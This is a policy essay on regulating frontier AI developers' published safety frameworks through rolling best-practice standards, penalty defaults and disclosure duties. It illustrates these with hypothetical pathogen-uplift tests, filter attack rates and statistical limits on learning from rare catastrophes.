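# Rolling standards and mandatory disclosure in the regulation of frontier AI safety frameworks

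## How regulation through published safety frameworks works

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that trains very capable artificial intelligence models states which severe risks it tests for, which results will make it act, and what it will then do. Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since passed laws that require the largest developers to have one. These laws leave much of the content to the companies, so someone has to judge its quality. One proposal is a rolling standard, a minimum for all companies that regulators would reset at intervals. Regulators would compare what companies promise and achieve, and base each new minimum on the best results.

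*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual definition of a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, on broad data, and people can then adapt them to many tasks. The word "could" matters because a developer has to start testing before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous. The paper itself describes its definition as too imprecise for a statute. US state laws instead use the amount of computation that goes into training, which is easier to measure, and set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations.

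### One risk, from test to published result

In a hypothetical example, a developer fears that its next model could help people with no laboratory training make a dangerous pathogen. It recruits 60 volunteers and gives half of them the model with its refusals switched off and the other half an ordinary search engine. Each volunteer writes a plan for making the pathogen, and biologists grade the plans without knowing which tool each volunteer used.

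The firm sets a threshold in writing before the test. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* explains thresholds as points, fixed in advance, above which further safeguards become necessary. Here, the model needs extra protection if more than one in ten of the assisted volunteers produce a plan that the biologists think would work. One of the 30 volunteers with the search engine succeeds, compared with seven of the 30 assisted volunteers. That is 23 per cent of the assisted group, so the model exceeds the threshold.

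Under its framework, the firm must now add safeguards. It trains the model to refuse such requests, installs a separate program that blocks suspicious questions and answers, and watches for accounts that keep trying. It also tightens security around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Engineers combine safeguards because each one misses some attacks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers using specially written inputs still got round models' safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

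Next, to decide whether to release the protected model, the firm pays outside specialists to attack it for 200 hours. If they fail, the firm releases the model. If they get past its protections, the firm delays the release or offers the model only to customers it has vetted. Finally, it publishes a transparency report that gives the test result and its reasons for going ahead but leaves out details that would help an attacker.

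Real cases are less clear-cut. Bengio and colleagues describe how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon, even though the companies had not shown that they would.

The developer in the example chose who the volunteers were, how long the attackers had and, most importantly, the figure of one in ten. A competitor could write "half of the assisted volunteers" into its own framework, get the same seven out of 30, and release an identical model with no extra safeguards while still following its framework exactly. Compliance (whether a firm follows its own framework) is therefore different from adequacy (whether the framework is good enough). An inspector can check compliance by comparing the framework with the firm's records. Adequacy is much harder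 to check because, according to Bengio and colleagues, developers still lack clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable, and many frameworks never connect a model's capabilities to the harm they might cause.

### Four ways to write the rule

Management-based regulation requires a firm to plan for a risk but lets the firm choose the measures. A government has at least three other options, and each requires the regulator to know different things.

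| Type of rule | In the pathogen case | What the regulator must know |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed measures | Every developer installs a specified filter | Which measure works for all firms, and for how long it will go on working |
| Required outcomes | No model may give untrained users more than a set amount of help | How to measure that help accurately and at reasonable cost |
| Approval before release | An official must agree before the model goes on sale | Enough about each new model to judge it before the public has used it |
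| Management-based regulation | The developer writes and carries out its own plan for the risk | What a competent plan looks like, and whether the firm is following it |

The reasoning behind three of these rows comes from *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003). A firm plans, then acts, then produces results for the public, and a rule can apply at any of those stages. Prescribing a measure makes sense where firms resemble one another and their technology is stable. Requiring an outcome makes sense where the government can measure the outcome cheaply. Where firms differ, methods change fast and the harm is hard to observe, both approaches work poorly, and a rule about planning becomes attractive because it leaves decisions to the people who know most about the risk.

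Food safety is one example. American meat inspectors used to rely on looking at and smelling carcasses, which does not detect microbes, and laboratory results can arrive after the meat has left the plant. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture told each plant to identify its own hazards, find the points in its process where it could control them, set a limit at each point and state what it would do if it exceeded that limit. An AI developer's threshold works in much the same way as these limits. Chemical accidents are a closer match for catastrophic AI risk, since no laboratory test can certify that a plant handles chemicals safely, and serious accidents are rare. US regulators turned to the same approach after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, which killed more than 2,000 people. A 1992 rule required firms to analyse what could go wrong in each process, write operating procedures and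 arrange an audit every three years.

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply the argument to AI. AI models differ in design, training data and use, they change quickly, and they can do harm in too many ways for a regulator to list. Coglianese and Crum write that a standard test can work for an AI-assisted car brake but suits a general-purpose model poorly. They still allow for fixed rules on well-understood problems, such as requiring chatbots to offer a crisis line to users who ask how to harm themselves.

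That argument is stronger for AI as a whole than for the small part of it that safety frameworks address. Only about a dozen companies had published or announced frameworks by late 2025, and these concentrate on a few risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and models acting on their own. It is easier to imagine a common test for one of those risks than for everything a model might do.

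Regulators already approve medicines and aircraft before release. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes such a system for frontier models, urges governments to consider it seriously but lists preparations they should pursue before applying it. The burden on the regulator is heavy because a wrong decision either releases a dangerous model or holds back a useful one. A milder variant is to approve the firm's plan instead of its product. Canada approved fish processors' plans in advance, while the US Food and Drug Administration checked plans afterwards, apparently because it had less money. There are so few frontier developers that the number of plans would hardly be an obstacle, but finding officials able to judge them might be.

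### Publishing, obeying and raising the minimum

A law can make a firm plan without making it publish the plan or carry it out. Massachusetts did exactly that with its Toxics Use Reduction Act. Large users of toxic chemicals had to study how they used them and draw up a plan for using less, which a state-authorised planner then certified. They did not have to follow the plan, and since the plans counted as proprietary, the public never saw them. Even so, Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80 per cent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. (That is a low bar, and the firms were reporting on themselves.)

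Coglianese and Lazer use a small model to explain why a firm would do what nobody obliges it to do. Let *C* be the cost of planning, *M* the firm's net gain from carrying out the plan, and E(*M*) the gain it expects before planning. Left alone, a firm will plan if E(*M*) is greater than *C*, and will carry out the plan if *M* turns out to be greater than zero. The Massachusetts law rested on the assumption that E(*M*) was below *C* but *M* was above zero, so firms would not look for savings on their own but would take what they found once the state made them look.

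Safeguards against pathogen misuse cost money and can delay a release, and most of the benefit of preventing a pandemic goes to people who are not the firm's customers. So E(*M*) is likely to be less than *C*, and *M* is likely to be negative. Coglianese and Lazer thought this situation was the most common. In it, the government has to enforce both planning and implementation, with penalties large and likely enough to outweigh what the firm saves by not complying.

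This kind of enforcement also gives a firm a reason to promise less, because it expects a penalty for breaking its promises. Coglianese and Lazer warn that a regulator who cannot evaluate the planning will probably get plans that minimise the firm's costs. The competitor's threshold of one half is an example of such a plan.

The duty to publish lets anyone see that one developer acts at one in ten and the other at one half, and the duty to obey holds each to its own threshold. The laxer firm can satisfy both duties indefinitely without changing its threshold. For that threshold to change, someone with authority has to compare the two frameworks, conclude that the stricter threshold is achievable, and make it, or something close to it, the minimum for the next cycle. The case for doing so rests on experimentalist governance, a theory of how regulators can learn by comparing the results of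 firms that chose different means. Food regulation at least shows that regulators can add a common minimum to plans that firms write themselves. The Department of Agriculture added its own limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* to the plants' individual plans.

### From licensing proposals to published frameworks

In 2023, months after ChatGPT's release, much of the policy discussion was about licences. OpenAI itself argued for licensing powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

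*Frontier AI Regulation*, from the same period, had 24 authors, including academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They thought frontier models were hard to regulate because dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and models spread. They called for standards, ways for regulators to see what developers were doing, and mechanisms to secure compliance, up to and including licences for the riskiest activities.

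Anderljung and colleagues described how safety practices could become law. Developers would try out practices, the good ones would become best practices and then formal standards, and governments could eventually turn those standards into legal requirements. The process had to "facilitate rapid iteration to keep pace with the technology", and they worried that governments might act too early and fix immature rules in place. This was an early but incomplete version of the rolling standard. Experts, developers and consumer representatives would agree on the standards together, but the paper's outline of that process has no rule for setting the minimum based on the best results that firms had achieved.

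Meanwhile, companies were writing their own rules. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. The idea spread at an intergovernmental summit in Seoul in May 2024, where companies signed the commitments in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The UK government initially named 16 signatories, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and the number later rose to 20.

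*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, quotes the commitments' central promises. Signatories would assess the risks of their models, including before release, set thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless they reduced it, and explain how they would keep risks within those thresholds. The full text does not specify the thresholds, but it also asks companies to explain how they set them and to take advice from trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate.

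Bengio and colleagues count at least twelve companies that had published or announced a framework by November 2025, more than half of them in 2025. Their list lacks six of the original sixteen signatories: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. They also cite a study which found that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly and were weakest on protecting model weights.

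Meanwhile, licensing lost ground. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills in the United States failed, while modest bills that matched what companies already did became law. Legislators thus adopted a form of regulation that the regulated firms had largely designed, which is one reason to examine whether it is adequate.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Nobody has run a rolling standard for frontier AI, so most of the evidence about it is indirect. Theory can explain how comparing firms might raise the minimum standard, and under what conditions the process would fail, but it cannot establish how often those conditions hold. Statutes define what a regulator can demand, but the regulator may lack the staff or the will to demand it.

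In older industries, researchers can measure a rule's effects statistically by comparing places or periods with and without it. Coglianese and Crum cite work that links state planning laws to lower toxic air pollution, and food-safety planning rules to fewer foodborne illnesses. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash gave an earlier, less favorable assessment. They thought the benefits of such strategies were too small or unreliable to make them the mainstay of environmental protection. All of this work depends on harms that occur often enough to count, unlike an engineered pandemic.

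To study rare disasters, researchers have to rely on case histories from fields such as nuclear power, offshore drilling and aviation. These can show how an industry shared information after an accident and what changed as a result, but not what would have happened without the rules. The famous cases may also not be typical.

Evidence from AI itself is more directly relevant but more limited. Comparing published frameworks can show which firms promise more and whether their thresholds are precise enough to check, but a firm may still ignore an excellent framework. Bengio and colleagues judged in November 2025 that it was too early to tell whether the new governance frameworks for general-purpose AI would achieve their safety aims. The first AI laws to take effect have since produced a record for 2026 that shows whether developers published what they had to, what they left out, and whether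 any authority objected. A few months without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the laws had made one less likely.

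## The experimentalist argument for rolling standards

In *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*, Dorf and Sabel (1998) described how a regulator could raise a minimum standard by comparing the firms it regulates. Under their "rolling best-practice rule", each firm must use methods at least as effective as the best practice the regulator has identified so far, so the obligation changes when someone finds a better practice.

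The experimentalist argument was a reaction to the way agencies usually set safety standards. Campaigners ask for a rule that would eliminate a risk. Producers answer that the rule would also stop production, since a construction worker tethered against every possible fall cannot build anything. The agency compromises on a list of equipment or a schedule of fines. Because the compromise took so much effort, people seldom reopen it, and the rule stays in force after the technology it was written for has been replaced.

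Dorf and Sabel describe two versions of their alternative. In the first, the least risky method becomes the standard for all firms after a grace period, and firms may adopt it or devise an equivalent. In the second, the regulator requires the most hazardous operators to improve by a set date, and the acceptable minimum rises as they do. Only the first version is a rolling standard in the strict sense.

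Basing a standard on a result that some firm has already achieved helps to settle arguments about feasibility. From the fight over air bags in American cars, Dorf and Sabel concluded that the most effective way to challenge a regulation is to argue that nobody can comply with it, which is much harder once somebody has. A rolling standard also makes it harder for firms to resist by doing nothing. If a law sets a distant deadline for a level of safety that no existing technology can reach, every firm can wait and later tell a court that the target was impossible. Under a rolling standard, a single firm that improves its safety sets the standard for the others. To prevent that, the firms would need an explicit agreement, which the authorities could detect.

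Some of this optimism depends on Dorf and Sabel's view that most industrial hazards came from the same faults as waste. A plant that leaks chemicals is losing its own product, so repairing the leak saves money as well as protecting the neighbours. An AI developer makes no comparable saving by filtering out questions about pathogens. Dorf and Sabel also recognised that some hazards are inseparable from an efficient product, and that some products, including software, change faster than anyone can fully test them. For fast-changing products, they recommended listing the points where a hazard could arise and comparing firms' precautions at each one, as in the food-safety plans of the 1990s. A regulator could do this for safeguards against pathogen misuse, but developers would have less reason of their own to cooperate.

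### A cycle in four steps

Sabel later developed the wider theory, experimentalist governance, with the legal scholar William Simon and with Jonathan Zeitlin, who studied it in the European Union. They describe a cycle in which a central body and several local ones set goals and revise them. The central body might be a school district and the local bodies its schools, or they might be a regulator and AI developers. *Minimalism and Experimentalism in the Administrative State* (Sabel and Simon, 2011) divides the cycle into four steps.

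The centre first consults the local bodies and outsiders with a stake. Together they agree on a broad goal, such as "good water status", and a provisional way to measure it. For AI, the goal might be that a released model gives untrained people almost no help in making a pathogen, and the measure might be the share of attacks that get past its safeguards.

Next, each developer chooses its own means. One trains its model to refuse, another puts more effort into a separate filter, and another sells only to customers it has checked.

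In return for that freedom, developers must report their results regularly and submit to peer review, which compares them with firms that took a different route to the same goal. Each must explain what it did and show that it considered alternatives and has either made progress or plausibly changed its plan. Dorf and Sabel wanted practitioners to take part in inspections alongside officials. The inspectors would find out what had kept a firm from meeting the benchmark or, if it had done well, ask whether the benchmark should be stricter.

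Finally, the centre uses the reviews to revise the goal, the measure and the procedure, and the cycle starts again. For example, reviewers might discover that counting successful attacks within a single account misses people who spread a dangerous request over several accounts. The regulator would then need a new measure as well as a new limit.

The later writings are more flexible than the 1998 article. In Sabel and Simon's version, many rules are presumptive, so a firm may depart from a rule if it discloses the departure and gives its reasons, which the EU calls "comply or explain". In *Democratic Experimentalism* (2017), they add that a regulator may make some features of the more successful plans mandatory, while usually letting firms substitute measures they can show are equally effective. A rolling standard depends on the regulator's power to make features mandatory, because it needs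 limits that every firm must meet.

### From provisional rules to a rising minimum

The argument for the cycle has four premises:

1. The regulator does not know in advance which measures will control the risk.
2. Each firm knows how its own measures have worked, but knows little about the alternatives that other firms have tried.
3. Comparing firms that pursued the same goal by different means produces knowledge that neither the regulator nor any single firm had.
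4. Technology and threats keep changing, so this knowledge goes out of date.

The regulator should therefore plan to revise its rules. The American philosopher John Dewey, whose work gave experimentalism its name, likewise wanted governments to treat policies as "working hypotheses" and revise them after observing their consequences.

For frontier AI, the first two premises are easy to accept. The third is harder to accept because it holds only if firms' results are comparable and firms report them honestly. Even if all four premises are true, they only support revising the rule. Raising every firm to the level of the best one also requires that the others can achieve the same result at a bearable cost. Grace periods and the freedom to use equivalent methods make this more plausible, but a regulator would still have to check it each time.

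The first premise also needs some care, because a regulator can lack knowledge in two ways. The Legal Process school, a group of American legal scholars whom Sabel and Simon regard as forerunners, assumed that firms understood both the problems and the solutions, while officials lacked the facts. If so, it is enough to get firms to share what they know. Sabel, Simon and Zeitlin instead emphasise uncertainty, under which firms do not know the answer either. Sabel and Simon define uncertainty as the inability to anticipate future states of the world, let alone assign them probabilities.

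AI regulators lack some information that developers have and some that nobody has yet. If a developer knows that its filter fails 12 per cent of the time and keeps quiet, a duty to disclose would solve the problem. But no developer can disclose which attacks next year's models will make possible, because nobody knows. The only way to learn is to try safeguards, compare the results and try again. A legislature also cannot give precise instructions about its goals when what it would want depends on facts that nobody has yet discovered.

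Sabel and Simon contrast their theory with "minimalism", which they associate especially with Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw regulation in the Obama administration. Minimalists distrust official discretion and prefer market-inspired tools such as cost-benefit analysis and tradable pollution permits. They have a serious objection to best-practice rules. The US Clean Air Act required polluters to match the "best available" technology, which imposed the same duty on firms with very different costs. Officials also had to work out which technology was best, although the firms held the information and had reasons to withhold it. With permits, firms that can cut pollution cheaply do so and sell their spare permits to the others.

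Dorf and Sabel reply that permits encourage secrecy. The further a firm is ahead of its competitors in know-how, the more it can earn from selling permits, so it keeps what it knows to itself and the others have to pay to reinvent it. A simpler reply for AI misuse is that good safeguards on one model don't make up for bad ones on another, because a person who wants help with a pathogen needs only one badly protected model. Pollution is different because emissions from two factories add up, so a clean factory can offset a dirty one.

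### Three developers over three cycles

Suppose that developers A, B and C each have a filter against requests for help with pathogens. The regulator asks them to run the same 1,000 attacks and report what percentage succeed. A reports 2 per cent, B reports 5 per cent and C reports 12 per cent.

The table shows these invented firms over three annual cycles under both versions of Dorf and Sabel's rule. The limit is the highest success rate the regulator will accept in the next cycle.

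| Cycle | A, B and C if the best result sets the limit | Next limit | A, B and C if the worst firm must improve | Next limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2%, 5%, 12% | 2% | 2%, 5%, 12% | below 12% |
| 2 | 1%, 2%, 2% | 1% | 2%, 5%, 8% | below 8% |
| 3 | 1%, 1%, 1% | 1% | 2%, 5%, 6% | below 6% |

If the best result sets the limit, B and C have to reach 2 per cent by the second cycle. They catch up, partly by copying A, while A improves to 1 per cent, which becomes the next limit. Nobody beats 1 per cent in the third cycle, so the limit stays there. Under the other version, only C has to improve, and after three cycles the limit is still looser than B's initial result.

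Firms can also use the comparison to learn from each other's methods, which the percentages do not show. Reviewers might find that A's filter checks whole conversations while C's checks one message at a time, which would explain much of the gap. They might also find that C, despite its poor score, catches people who spread a request over several accounts, something A had never looked for.

A has mixed motives. Any improvement it reports becomes its own obligation the following year, possibly for a new model that is harder to protect, so it might prefer to stop at 2 per cent. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Dorf and Sabel expect leading firms to keep improving, because an innovator benefits when its method becomes the public standard and its competitors have to spend money catching up while it works on the next improvement. A will probably keep improving if doing so is cheap, but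 it has good reason to hold back if further improvement is expensive.

Now suppose that each firm designs its own test, mixing familiar attacks copied from the internet with new ones written by specialists. A's filter lets through 1 per cent of the familiar attacks and 21 per cent of the new ones. C's filter is better against both kinds, letting through none of the familiar attacks and 15 per cent of the new ones. But 95 per cent of the attacks in A's test are familiar, so A reports that 2 per cent get through (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 21). In C's test 80 per cent of the attacks are new, so C reports 12 per cent (0.8 × 15). In a common test with equal numbers of each kind, A's filter would have let through 11 per cent and C's 7.5 per cent.

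A regulator who took the published figures at face value would tell C to copy a worse filter. C would also have a reason to test itself less severely. Small tests can mislead too. A firm that tries 50 attacks and sees one succeed can report a failure rate of 2 per cent, but a filter with a true failure rate of 5 per cent would let through one or none of 50 attacks about 28 per cent of the time.

Finally, suppose that all three run the common test honestly but A withholds its result. B's 5 per cent is the best result the regulator can see, so it becomes the limit. C has to improve but B does not, and nobody else learns that 2 per cent was possible. If B also withholds its result, the regulator will treat C's 12 per cent as best practice.

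### Why a firm would report a bad result

The main answer is a penalty default, a harsh rule that applies if a firm will not cooperate. The idea comes from contract law, where standard rules fill the gaps in incomplete contracts. If the standard rule is unwelcome enough, the parties have a reason to write down what they want. *Adaptive Ecosystem Management and Regulatory Penalty Defaults* (Karkkainen, 2003) brought the idea to environmental regulation, and *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen, 2006) gives five American examples. One is California's Proposition 65, under which a business that exposes people to a listed toxic chemical must warn them unless it can show that the risk is insignificant. This gives the business a reason to find out how large the risk is. Sabel and Simon's example is the US Endangered Species Act, which stops a property developer from building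 where endangered species live unless it agrees on a conservation plan with local stakeholders.

For AI, the default could be that a firm that refuses the common test may offer its model only to customers it has vetted. Whether the firm reports a bad result honestly also depends on how much it would lose by doing so, *S*. Let *P* be what it loses under the default, and *q* the chance that the regulator catches it withholding or doctoring the result. A firm that cares only about money will report honestly if *S* is less than *q* times *P*.

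Suppose a bad report would force C to spend $10 million on its filter, restricted sales would cost it $200 million, and the regulator would catch a doctored test one time in ten. Then *S* is $10 million and *qP* is $20 million, so C reports honestly. If the regulator adds a $50 million fine for the bad result, *S* rises to $60 million and C is better off cheating. Penalty defaults are better at preventing silence than at preventing cheating, because the regulator is certain to notice an open refusal (*q* = 1).

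Sabel and Simon reach a similar conclusion about sanctions. They argue that harsh sanctions deter disclosure by making it riskier, and can also crowd out voluntary cooperation by making firms more calculating. An experimentalist regulator is therefore more likely to impose heavy penalties for failing to plan or report than for causing unintended harm under a vague standard. It keeps some drastic powers, such as the power to close a nuclear plant or food processor that deliberately or persistently misses mandatory standards.

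This advice is hard to reconcile with a rising minimum. Each time the limit gets stricter, more results become violations, and admitting to one becomes riskier. A grace period helps because C can report 12 per cent in the first cycle without breaking any rule. It helps less in later cycles, when C must say whether it has met the limit.

Dorf and Sabel also rely on peer pressure. They expected local governments that feared looking bad to obstruct comparison, perhaps by grouping themselves with others that did equally little or by using measures that only insiders could interpret. They thought such obstruction works only as long as almost no government wants to learn. If a few governments publish comparable results, dissatisfied residents elsewhere can ask why their own government's results are worse, and the laggards have to produce figures to defend themselves. AI developers answer instead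 to customers and investors, who may care much less about a risk that falls mainly on others.

The duty to give reasons puts a different kind of pressure on a firm. A developer that acts only when half of its assisted volunteers succeed would have to defend that figure to engineers from other firms, who know how feasible a stricter one is. These engineers would be harder to mislead than most officials, but they work for competitors and might be too harsh, or too lenient if their own firm's review came next.

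### When the theory applies

Sabel and Zeitlin set two conditions. First, policymakers must face strategic uncertainty, meaning they do not know which approach will achieve their goal. If they knew that one filter was best, they could prescribe it. Second, no single actor can be powerful enough to impose its preferred solution without taking account of the others, because such an actor would have little reason to take part in the comparison.

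Frontier AI clearly meets the first condition. It probably meets the second for now, since several developers compete and governments depend on them for information. That could change if one developer got so far ahead that the regulator could learn little about its models from competitors' results.

Dorf and Sabel add that at least some participants have to want to solve the problem, and that a new system needs protection from litigation until it has had time to show whether it works. Sabel and Simon warn that organisations which adopt the outward forms without sincerely wanting to change may produce only unproductive paperwork and meetings. Participants can also manipulate the measure, as teachers do when they teach to the test. A developer could do the same by training its filter on the regulator's 1,000 attacks. The regulator would have to keep changing the attacks, which would make it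 harder to compare results from one year to the next.

Sabel and Simon, who helped develop the theory, wrote in 2011 that they were not claiming that any of the systems they discussed had proved more effective than the alternatives, although other researchers have measured how some comparable rules affected pollution and drinking water. Dorf and Sabel assumed that it is usually best to test a plausible idea in practice, and they wanted to make it hard to stop an experiment just by imagining possible harms. That assumption is much harder to accept if the harm is irreversible or if firms must keep what they learn secret.

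### Legal certainty, democracy and capture

The political theorist William Scheuerman argues in *Democratic Experimentalism or Capitalist Synchronization?* that experimentalists do not take the traditional virtues of the rule of law seriously enough. Those virtues usually include clarity and enough stability for people to plan around the rules. A developer that started training a model when the limit was 5 per cent and finished when it was 2 per cent could reasonably complain. Scheuerman also suspects that experimentalism may adapt the legal system to the speed of modern capitalism instead of taming it.

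In *The Institutional Configuration of Deweyan Democracy*, Simon (2011) asks how social norms can be open to continuous reassessment and still provide the stability social order needs. He looks for an answer in modern manufacturing. At Toyota, rules govern the work in detail, but the firm treats departures from them as signs of a fault in the system and revises the rules as it goes. Sabel and Simon argue that this keeps rules close to actual practice, so an outsider can learn from them what people really do. An old rule that officials have quietly stopped enforcing gives less certainty than it appears to.

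I think this is a good answer to the complaint about planning, provided the regulator publishes its method for resetting the limit and gives enough notice.

Scheuerman's other suspicion is harder to answer, because a minimum standard based on the best firm's result can only move as fast as the industry does. If all three developers stopped improving at 5 per cent, the standard would stay there too.

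A minimum of this kind also lets companies decide, in effect, how much danger the public has to accept. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, call a similar problem in AI regulation a democratic deficit. When governments rely too heavily on industry for technical standards, private actors make value judgements that democratically accountable ones should make. (Jack Clark is himself a co-founder of Anthropic.)

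The experimentalists reply that their system gives the public more influence than ordinary regulation does. Public bodies set the broad goals, outsiders help to revise them, and courts check that the agency has carried out the comparison. Dorf and Sabel would also give citizens who use public services a legal right to take part. Sabel and Simon quote Dewey's remark that "only the man who wears the shoe knows where it pinches".

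That reply works better for schools than for engineered pathogens, where everybody is at risk and almost nobody has relevant experience. It also doesn't address the possibility that two per cent is the best any firm has achieved but still more than a legislature would tolerate. In that case, the legislature needs to set an absolute limit as well as a rolling one. A related worry is that small experiments distract from fundamental choices, such as whether anyone should build certain models at all. Dorf and Sabel respond, in what they call a credo, that a country can adopt experimentalism piecemeal and abandon it in the same way, so larger choices remain open.

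Capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, is a danger for any system where officials and practitioners work side by side. Sabel and Simon list it among the reasons older American price regulation failed, since established firms had used regulators' decisions to protect themselves from challengers. A rolling standard could help incumbents in a new way, because Developer A could push for a limit that only a company with its budget can meet. The advantage that Dorf and Sabel see as a reward for innovation would then keep competitors out.

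Dorf and Sabel answer that keeping a distance from industry never worked well either. The agencies of the 1930s needed inside information and formed complicated alliances to get it. James Landis, who helped found the US financial regulator, played accountants off against company treasurers to learn what firms could reasonably disclose. Under experimentalism, officials would get this information in public view and from several firms at once, which should make it harder for any one firm to mislead them.

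One of Dorf and Sabel's historical examples is less reassuring. At the end of 1917 a reform movement set up a council of residents in a district of Cincinnati, alongside a council of doctors and other local occupations. Preventive medicine improved, but when the residents disagreed with the doctors, who had a near-monopoly on medical care, they could do little except argue. A few obstructive doctors could block progress. A regulator with no engineers of its own could find itself in a similar position with AI developers.

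### Applications to AI

Few writers seem to have applied the theory explicitly to AI. *MARLA* (2026), a paper on how regulators can learn under the EU's AI Act, cites Dorf and Sabel as well as *Global Experimentalist Governance*, a 2014 article by de Búrca, Keohane and Sabel. More often, writers on AI reach similar ideas from other starting points. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) draws on the study of complex systems to argue that AI governance should include continuous monitoring, feedback and revision. It also recommends testing policies in computer simulations before adopting them. Dorf and Sabel would probably see simulations as at most a supplement to real experiments, which they thought were worth running because reflection could not predict the results.

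Hadfield and Clark's own proposal is closer to minimalism. Governments would set the goals, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best technical methods of meeting them. Competition would largely replace the peer review that experimentalists rely on. ARI, an American advocacy group, instead proposes in a blueprint that the federal government hold developers' published frameworks to minimum standards that define what counts as adequate.

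## How secrecy and catastrophic risk limit the argument

Dorf and Sabel's advice to test plausible ideas in practice is good as long as people can learn from the failures, which requires failures to be fairly frequent, visible and survivable. Food poisoning in restaurants meets these conditions. Some customers fall ill every year, inspectors can often trace an outbreak to one kitchen, and other kitchens can then change how they store chicken. A pandemic engineered with help from an AI model might meet none of them. It might happen once in a century or never, investigators might not learn which model the attacker used, and a better rule would come too late for those already killed.

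The theory also assumes that firms can show each other what they have learned. In frontier AI, some of that knowledge is commercially valuable and some of it would help an attacker.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose that developers have released 60 frontier models without a disaster. Let *p* be the chance that a single release leads to one, and assume that *p* is the same for every release and that releases do not affect each other. The chance of *n* clean releases in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that is still plausible, statisticians usually look for the value at which so long a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

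(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p* the solution is approximately *p* = 3/*n*. After 60 releases without a disaster, the upper 95 per cent bound on the chance of disaster per release is 3/60, or 5 per cent.

Drug researchers use this "rule of three" when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that a drug may still have a side effect that did not appear in a trial. The true chance of an AI disaster could be far below the 5 per cent bound, but 60 clean releases are too few to prove it. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean releases.

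Even this calculation favors developers, because the next model will probably be more capable than the previous 60. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking, about any report of zero events, how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they followed for how long. A model that went on sale last month has had little time to cause harm, and anyone using it to plan an attack will try to hide the fact.

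Comparing developers is even harder for a regulator. Suppose that each of Developer A's releases has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, while each of Developer C's has a one in 50 chance, which is 20 times worse. If both release 20 models, there is a 65 per cent chance that neither has a disaster, which would leave the regulator with two identical records and no best practice to copy.

### How far an annual review falls behind

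If a measure of capability doubles every *D* months and a regulator reviews its standard every *T* months, the measure grows by a factor of 2 to the power *T*/*D* between reviews. With a doubling time of four months and an annual review, it grows by a factor of eight. If the regulator also needs six months to collect results and set the new limit, the evidence behind the limit is 18 months old by the end of the cycle, and the measure has grown by a factor of about 23.

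Four months is a realistic doubling time for one well-known measure, METR's estimate of the longest programming tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a human programmer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The estimate therefore doubled every 4.7 months over the whole period and every 3.4 months since o1. The last estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time since o1 could be between two and five months.

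These figures measure capability, and risk may grow at a different rate. A model that can complete programming tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as likely to help someone make a pathogen. The risk might hardly change if safeguards improve too, or it might jump when the model masters one difficult step. Naam also argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI completes much shorter tasks than the charts predict, and says the gap is growing.

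Progress on benchmarks may be speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR warned that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify and might overstate the improvement.

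A fixed limit on the share of attacks that get past a filter, such as 2 per cent, allows more danger as models become more capable, because an attacker who gets through gets more help. The regulator could review the limit every four months, which would keep the increase in danger between reviews to a factor of two, but a six-month grace period would then last longer than the review cycle. It may be more practical to start a review whenever test results jump, and to give the regulator emergency powers to use between reviews.

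### Learning from smaller failures

Experimentalists can reply that nobody needs to wait for a disaster to learn. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for intensive care in India, defines a near miss as an unplanned event that did no harm but could have. Near misses are much more common than deaths, so hospitals can study them to find unsafe practices. AI developers have near misses too, such as when staff discover that a customer has got most of the way to a dangerous set of instructions. Developers can also learn from test results and from incidents at other firms.

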